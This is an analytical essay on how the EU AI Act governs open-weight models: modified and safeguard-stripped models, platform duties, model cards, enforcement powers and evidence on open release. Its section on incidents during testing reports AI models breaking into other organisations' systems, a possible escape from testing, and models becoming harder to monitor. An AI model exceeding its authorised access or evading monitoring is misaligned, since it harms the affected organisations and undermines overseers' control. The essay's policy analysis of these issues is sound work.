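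Comparing a modified model's capabilities with the original's would identify a modification that used little compute but made the model much more capable, which the compute threshold would miss. It could also deal with the five companies that each add a fifth of the original compute, because if each improved the model, the comparison would show their combined effect.

The distance measure would not detect a modification that only removes safeguards. The model can do the same things before and after, so its capability levels stay at 5, 4, 4 and 3 and the distance is zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risks, may change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave measuring tendencies to future work.

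Their other method compares the probabilities the two versions give each answer in a multiple-choice test. They recommend ignoring any probability outside the listed answers. Suppose a safe model puts 99% of its probability on refusing a dangerous question, 0.8% on answer A and 0.1% each on B and C. A version stripped of its refusals puts 80% on A and 10% each on B and C. When the refusal is ignored and the remaining probabilities are rescaled to total 100%, both versions score 80%, 10% and 10%, so this method can also miss the change.

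A regulator could also directly test how often each version of a model refuses dangerous requests. That would identify models whose safeguards had been removed, but it would also apply to people who weakened the safeguards by accident. A hospital that fine-tuned a systemic-risk model on clinical letters might become the provider of a new systemic-risk model. It would also have to run the tests to find out, whereas it can check the compute threshold with a short calculation.

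To reduce this burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest experiments on the most common ways of modifying models. Researchers would vary one method at a time, measure how the model's behaviour changes, and look for a simple figure that predicts the change. The amount of compute used will not always predict it. Quantisation, for example, stores the weights less precisely to save memory, and can change a model's behaviour without further training.

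### Duties for platforms

Tse and colleagues see the sites that distribute models, and the companies that run models for others, as the main remaining places to control access after release. A repository can check who uploads a model, remove a dangerous one and keep a record of where a modified version came from. Tse and colleagues note that the original model's terms of use currently often do not carry over when people upload modified versions.

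A repository cannot test millions of models for dangerous abilities. If the law made it liable for what it missed, it would probably take down anything that looked suspicious, including models that safety researchers had stripped of safeguards to study them. The uploader could also post the files elsewhere, perhaps on a site with no rules.

The case for duties is stronger for companies that run modified models on their own servers, because they can monitor use much as the developer of a hosted model can. Very large models need expensive hardware, so many people who want to use them will depend on such companies. Requiring these companies to monitor for serious misuse would restore some of the lost safeguards, but it would not reach a well-funded criminal group with its own chips or anyone using a model small enough for a home computer.

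### Documentation that follows the model

People who modify a model in good faith may still cause harm because they do not know what they have downloaded. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones. Many cards warned that a model might produce harmful content without explaining what the developer had tested or when the safeguards failed.

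Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card. It would name the models that a new model is derived from or learned from, explain how its developer trained it to behave safely, and describe how it responds to realistic attempts at misuse. They would combine the card with a standard use policy and a version of the Apache 2.0 licence that includes the policy. The modified licence matters because the ordinary one grants such broad rights that a separate list of forbidden uses has little legal force. Most of Alibaba's Qwen models have this problem. They carry the ordinary Apache licence, and the company's usage policy is on its website but not mentioned in their model cards.

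Developers write these cards and have reason to present their models favourably. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest outside audits and checks by platforms. They also doubt that developers could enforce licences in court against people in many countries, so they suggest relying partly on users to report violations and on platforms to remove repeat offenders.

Chae and colleagues expect the card containing a model's safety information to become detached as people modify and repost the files, and they leave the solution to future work. One of their ideas is for developers to sign cards cryptographically, so that anyone can check that a card is genuine and unaltered. A signature would help a hospital confirm that it had the developer's original safety information. It could not stop someone from deleting the card, and people who deliberately remove safeguards have the most reason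 to delete it.

### Developer responsibility or control over use

One argument for holding the developer responsible is that it has the training records, engineers and money to test a model properly, while a company that downloads the weights may have none of these. As Yew and colleagues note, the Act recognises that parties further up the supply chain may be better placed to prevent harm. The developer is also a single party that the AI Office can find, and safeguards built in before release reach everyone who downloads the model, even if some later remove them.

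The case for holding the developer responsible weakens once other people have changed the model. A developer cannot supervise thousands of modified versions, and if the law held it responsible for all of them, its only safe choice would be to keep the weights private. Businesses would also have less reason to test the models they use if they knew the developer would be liable for their mistakes.

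Those who would regulate use instead can argue that the user has control. An employer knows that it is ranking job applicants and can check the rankings for bias, while the developer cannot. Article 25 already works this way. But this approach depends on users whom the authorities can find and who have something to lose. It does little to stop someone from using a model stripped of its safeguards to attack a power station, because that person is already breaking criminal law and compliance rules will not deter them. Requirements on the developer's work before release may be the only regulatory measure that comes early enough to prevent such an attack.

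The two approaches can therefore cover different risks, but dividing the duties scatters responsibility among many parties. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that requiring providers to pass on information does not solve this problem. They are writing about AI agents, but the same is true of a model that passes from a developer to a modifier, a host and a business. Each can meet its own duties and reasonably assume that one of the others checked for faults.

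The present arrangement is weakest when someone deliberately removes the safeguards from a systemic-risk model and publishes the result. Full provider duties would be disproportionate for a hobbyist, but having no duties seems too lenient for someone who gives thousands of people such a model. Lawmakers could instead require anyone who publishes a stripped version to label it, name the original model and notify the AI Office. This would take an hour and need no safety team. Many of the intended targets would ignore the rule, but it would give platforms a clear reason to remove unlabelled copies, and researchers who publish stripped models for study could easily show that they were complying.

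## Judging enforcement and the effect on open release so far

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. In the first four months, the only formal step it made public was to ask companies for information. It named only two recipients, OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their most capable models on their own servers, so there is little direct evidence of how enforcement works on open weights. Developers' decisions are better evidence of whether the Act has discouraged open release, but most of them have several possible explanations.

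### What the Commission can order

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says it may use its formal powers when informal talks with a provider are not enough. Most of these powers are less effective once people have downloaded a model.

| Power | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | The provider can supply test results and records of use | The provider has test results, but records only from its own service |
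| Evaluate the model | The provider must give access | The Commission can download the released version |
| Require risk mitigation | The provider can add a filter for every user at once | A safer version reaches only those who install it |
| Restrict or withdraw the model | The provider can block European users | Official downloads stop |
| Recall the model | The provider switches it off | Existing copies keep working |
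| Fine the provider | The provider pays and can still correct the model | The provider pays, but the copies stay as they are |

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million maximum applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined three-quarters of it. Fines must be proportionate, so the Commission is unlikely to demand anything close to that from a small laboratory. But relative to turnover, a small open-weight developer still faces a much higher maximum than Meta or Alibaba.

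Recall is the hardest power to apply to published weights. The Act defines recall only for AI systems, as a measure "aiming to" return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. If the Commission applied that definition to models, a developer could comply by making a serious attempt at recall, such as asking companies it knows are using the model to stop, even though copies would remain.

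Those companies could refuse to stop if the model was released under Apache 2.0, because that licence is irrevocable. The developer of a systemic-risk model could instead write a licence that ends if the Commission orders a recall, since such models don't qualify for the open-source exemption anyway. National authorities supervise most AI systems, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, so they could also act against some products built on the model. A recall could therefore end much of a model's commercial use in Europe, but it would do far less to stop criminals from using the model, and criminal use is the likely reason for recalling a dangerous open-weight model.

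### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported the requests on 26 August in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

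The Commission sent one set of requests to developers of some of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that it wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release. The Commission did not write to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some of them.

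These questions suit hosted models best, because once developers publish a model's weights, they no longer have to protect them and can hardly monitor them. The question about external evaluators is more useful for open weights, especially if the AI Office asks what access the evaluators had before publication.

The other set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The open-source exemption covers neither duty, so a company that gives its model away under Apache 2.0 could have received a request. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported that the Commission did not disclose the recipients or their countries. It is therefore impossible to tell how many of them publish open weights.

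The duty to publish a training summary is one of the easiest to enforce against an open-weight developer. The AI Office can see whether the summary is public, and a developer that has not published one can still do so long after people have downloaded the model.

It is less clear how binding the requests were. Mätzler says they were titled "Simple request for information". Companies may ignore a simple request under the rules for AI systems, but Mondaq says that providers of general-purpose models can be fined for ignoring one. According to Euractiv, the Commission would send a second request before imposing a fine, and could fine the company if it ignored that too. A provider should therefore treat the first letter as binding, although it would probably get a second chance.

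### Incidents during testing

In October, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both companies had disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, citing Euronews, reported that the Commission considered the companies' voluntary accounts inadequate. The Commission had not found that either company had broken the Act.

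The Act may not cover these incidents, a possibility that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised. It covers tests in real-world conditions but generally excludes other research and testing before a model reaches the market. Experts therefore doubted that it applied, according to Hardwareluxx. A Commission official disagreed, arguing that the Act could apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market.

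This dispute matters even more for open weights, because the Commission can prevent copies from spreading only if it acts before the upload. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The early notification duty supports this view, but developers can cite the research exclusion against it.

On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the number of incidents, the models involved and what had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had answered the first requests and that the AI Office was analysing their replies, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that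 companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Staff and the pace of enforcement

In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for using the new powers had 36 staff. A few days later, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the AI Office was gaining another 38 people to monitor AI companies. Neither report says the new staff would join the same unit, so the two figures should not be added together.

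A team of this size can write to 30 companies but would struggle to test that many models, because one serious evaluation of biological or cyber risks can take several specialists weeks. The AI Office can appoint outside experts, and Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

An employee may be the only person willing to reveal that a developer skipped a test before publishing its weights. Companies that build on a model can also complain to the AI Office, according to Mondaq. These complaints could help with open-weight models, because the companies may find a fault that the developer would never see.

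Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups asked the Commission to use its powers early. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI said that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, and that regulators should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. In November, three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. According to Uuk, they also wanted the EU to be able to check companies' claims about computing power and test results instead of relying on declarations.

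Four months without a fine is not necessarily a failure. The Commission had only just received the first answers, and a company could challenge a poorly prepared decision in court. The Commission also faces political pressure from President Trump, who had threatened the EU with "a very big price" over its fines on American technology companies. But a slow start does more harm with open weights, because any dangerous model published in the meantime stays in circulation. If the AI Office has to choose, it should first evaluate models that developers plan to publish soon.

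### Chinese developers and other providers outside the EU

The Commission's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reported that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, but did not name them. AP gave DeepSeek as an example of a company that the AI Office would monitor.

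The EU may find it difficult to make foreign companies comply. Alibaba sells cloud services in Europe and could lose business there, but a laboratory that earns its money in China and gives its weights away has less reason to pay a fine or fear exclusion from the EU market. If its model is freely licensed and below the systemic-risk threshold, it does not need a representative in the EU.

The Commission has more influence over how European businesses use such a model. A company that builds it into a recruitment tool, for example, will have to meet the rules for high-risk systems once those rules take effect. But they do not require the company to repeat the developer's assessment of biological or cyber risks.

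Unequal enforcement could also change who publishes open models. A European developer that takes its duties seriously might delay a release, while a foreign competitor with little business in the EU publishes a similar model immediately. The number of open models might hardly change, but more of them would come from companies that the AI Office cannot easily influence. The Commission should enforce the Act against foreign providers too, although it may need help from some of their governments.

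### Who signed the Code of Practice

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the Code, according to Soares. X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also warned that the Code would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe and harm European companies that wanted to build on them, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

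His complaint about uncertainty is reasonable for an open-weight developer, but refusing to sign leaves Meta with the same duties under the Act. Meta may also have wanted to avoid commitments on copyright, or to keep pressure on the EU to weaken the rules.

Other companies objected to the rules and still signed the Code. The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) reports that Mistral was among more than 45 companies that asked the Commission to postpone the Act by two years. The Decoder also reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had called the Code unworkable. Public complaints are therefore a poor guide to what a company will do, and its decision to sign or refuse the Code is little indication of whether it will publish weights.

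### Meta's restrictions on European users

The licence terms for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, are better evidence that European rules can affect open release. They denied individuals living in the EU and companies based there the rights to the models that process images. The same restriction applied to every Llama 4 model in 2025, since all of them can process images.

Meta blamed the unpredictability of European regulation for the restriction. When it announced the policy in July 2024, it was in a dispute with data protection authorities about training models on Europeans' posts, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were still a year away. Data protection law is therefore more likely than the AI Act to have caused the original restriction, although the approaching duties may have given Meta another reason to keep it for Llama 4.

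Under the Commission's later guidelines, the terms would also not have kept Meta outside the Act, because they let people in the EU use products that contained the models.

Some Chinese releases have stricter terms. Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo, a video generator it released in December 2024, does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. All three have strict data protection laws, but the UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. This suggests that the Act was not Tencent's only concern.

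Such clauses mainly affect people who follow the rules. A European company with a legal department will avoid the model, while anyone else can usually download the files. The clauses can therefore deprive European businesses of a model without making Europe much safer.

### Meta's closed and open Muse models

In April 2026, Meta, a major open-weight developer, replaced Llama with Muse Spark as its leading model and kept the new model's weights private. A critic of the AI Act could point out that Meta did this shortly before enforcement began.

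The Act gave Meta only a weak reason to withhold the weights. Article 55 places the same duties on providers of open and closed models with systemic risk, and Meta withheld the weights worldwide when it could have excluded only Europe, as it had before. The safety duties are easier to meet when a company keeps a model on its own servers, so the Act may have contributed. But Meta also had a commercial reason to stop giving rivals its most expensive work. In July 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had written that very advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it released openly.

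Meta then published the much smaller Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 in August 2026, after enforcement had started. The open-source exemption rewards this choice, but it also makes business sense, because a small open model can attract developers without giving away the company's best product.

### Developers that kept publishing

OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 in August 2025, three days after the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. Mistral released Mistral Large 3 under the same licence in December 2025. Its previous large model, Mistral Large 2, had a research-only licence, so Mistral's terms became more open after the duties began.

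The exemption could have encouraged Mistral to change its licence, but only if the new model was below the systemic-risk threshold. Mistral Large 3 uses 41 billion parameters per token and would reach the threshold at about 41 trillion training tokens. Mistral may also have changed the licence because Chinese companies were already offering strong models under licences that allowed commercial use. Mistral Large 4 would be better evidence that a signatory can publish a systemic-risk model if its weights are available to everyone and its training compute exceeds the threshold.

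Chinese developers also continued to publish open-weight models. Alibaba released its Qwen3.5 models in February 2026, and Z.AI published GLM-5.3 about four weeks after enforcement began. Open weights help these developers win foreign customers who do not want to send their data to China. Customers can also run the models on their own computing power, which helps developers with limited access to advanced chips.

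These releases show that the Act has not ended open release. They are weaker evidence that it has no effect, because developers might publish despite the added burden, or because they do not expect the Commission to enforce it. The releases also exclude any models that companies decided not to publish.

### References to the Act on Hugging Face

Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, looked for signs of the Act's influence across Hugging Face. They collected public repositories for models, datasets and demonstration apps created up to 2 September 2026, a month after enforcement began. They searched the repositories' description pages (called cards), users' discussions and developers' notes on file changes. Two researchers sorted every match by hand and agreed on 96% of them before discussing their differences.

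One of the search terms, "AIA", is also the language code for Arosi, so the results needed careful sorting. Removing false matches and text in other languages left 1,394 cards that mentioned the Act, out of about 4.2 million (0.033%). For models alone, the figure was 1,012 out of about two million, or roughly one in 2,000.

About 81% of the cards that mentioned the Act made a claim about compliance or responsibility, often in a sentence or two. Some developers said their model complied, and others told users that compliance was up to them. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that these statements were more about who was responsible than about how anyone had complied. Nine cards claimed that some or all of the Act did not apply. One treated 10^23 FLOP as a limit in the Act, although the figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

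Only 41 discussions mentioned the Act. Fifteen alleged a violation, but one user started ten of those, and other users reported that person as spam in three cases. Public complaints on the platform therefore do not yet help the AI Office much in finding violations.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that documentation on Hugging Face is inadequate and suggest that the platform offer templates and automatic checks. Templates would be useful, particularly for small developers who do not know which rules apply to them. But the low number of model cards that mention the Act is weak evidence that developers are breaking the law, because most models on Hugging Face probably have no provider duties. Many are too small to be general-purpose models, or are modified versions that took too little computation to make the modifier a provider. If only 1,000 of the two million model cards belonged to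 providers with duties, and all of those mentioned the Act, the share mentioning it would be only 0.05%.

A developer can also comply without mentioning the Act, for instance by publishing its copyright policy and training summary on its own website, or claim to comply without having done anything. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that neither a mention of the Act nor the lack of one proves whether a developer complied. They also left out private repositories and those that require users to accept conditions before downloading. Some developers might have introduced such conditions because of the Act.

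One notice in the study directly explains why support for open models ended. It announced that the owner had deprecated Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators from Stability AI, partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements for the EU AI Act in 2026" and partly to tidy up the company's range of models.

This is better evidence than a general complaint about regulation, because the owner linked the Act to a particular decision. But the two models dated from 2022 and Stability AI had already published newer ones, so the Act may have influenced when the company dropped them more than whether it did.

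### How to isolate the Act's effect

Researchers would need to estimate what developers would have done without the Act to find out whether it has reduced open release. They could compare models just above the systemic-risk threshold with models just below it, before and after the duties took effect. The table gives invented figures for the share of new models whose developers published the weights.

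| Training compute | Before August 2025 | After August 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 10^25 FLOP | 40% | 25% | −15 points |
| Just below 10^25 FLOP | 60% | 55% | −5 points |

If A is the share above the threshold and B the share below it, the estimated effect is:

(A after − A before) − (B after − B before) = (25 − 40) − (55 − 60) = −10 percentage points

The five-point fall below the threshold reflects changes that affected both groups, such as a general move towards charging for models. The remaining ten points would be the estimated effect of the extra duties for systemic-risk models.

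This would work only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. The most capable models are also the most profitable and potentially the most dangerous, so developers may have become more reluctant to publish them for reasons unrelated to the Act. There are also few models this large. With 20 models in the upper group, a fall of ten percentage points would amount to two decisions, perhaps both by the same company.

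Developers could also have reacted before August 2025, since the final text had been public for a year. Some might deliberately keep their training compute just under the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and this comparison might not show that effect of the Act. Researchers could look for an unusual number of models slightly below the threshold, but many developers do not disclose enough to calculate their models' training compute.

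Researchers could also compare licence terms for EU and British users. The UK has data protection rules similar to the EU's but no equivalent of the AI Act. If more developers began to exclude EU users but still allowed British ones, the Act would become a more likely explanation. Researchers would still have to check whether EU and UK regulators were enforcing data protection law in the same way, which was one of the complications in Meta's case.

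The AI Office could get better evidence than either comparison provides. It can learn from early notifications about models that never become public. It could ask providers whether they considered publishing the weights and, if they decided against it, why. Companies might exaggerate the Act's influence in the hope of weaker rules, so the AI Office should ask for internal documents from the time of the decision. It could then publish totals without naming companies or revealing their plans.
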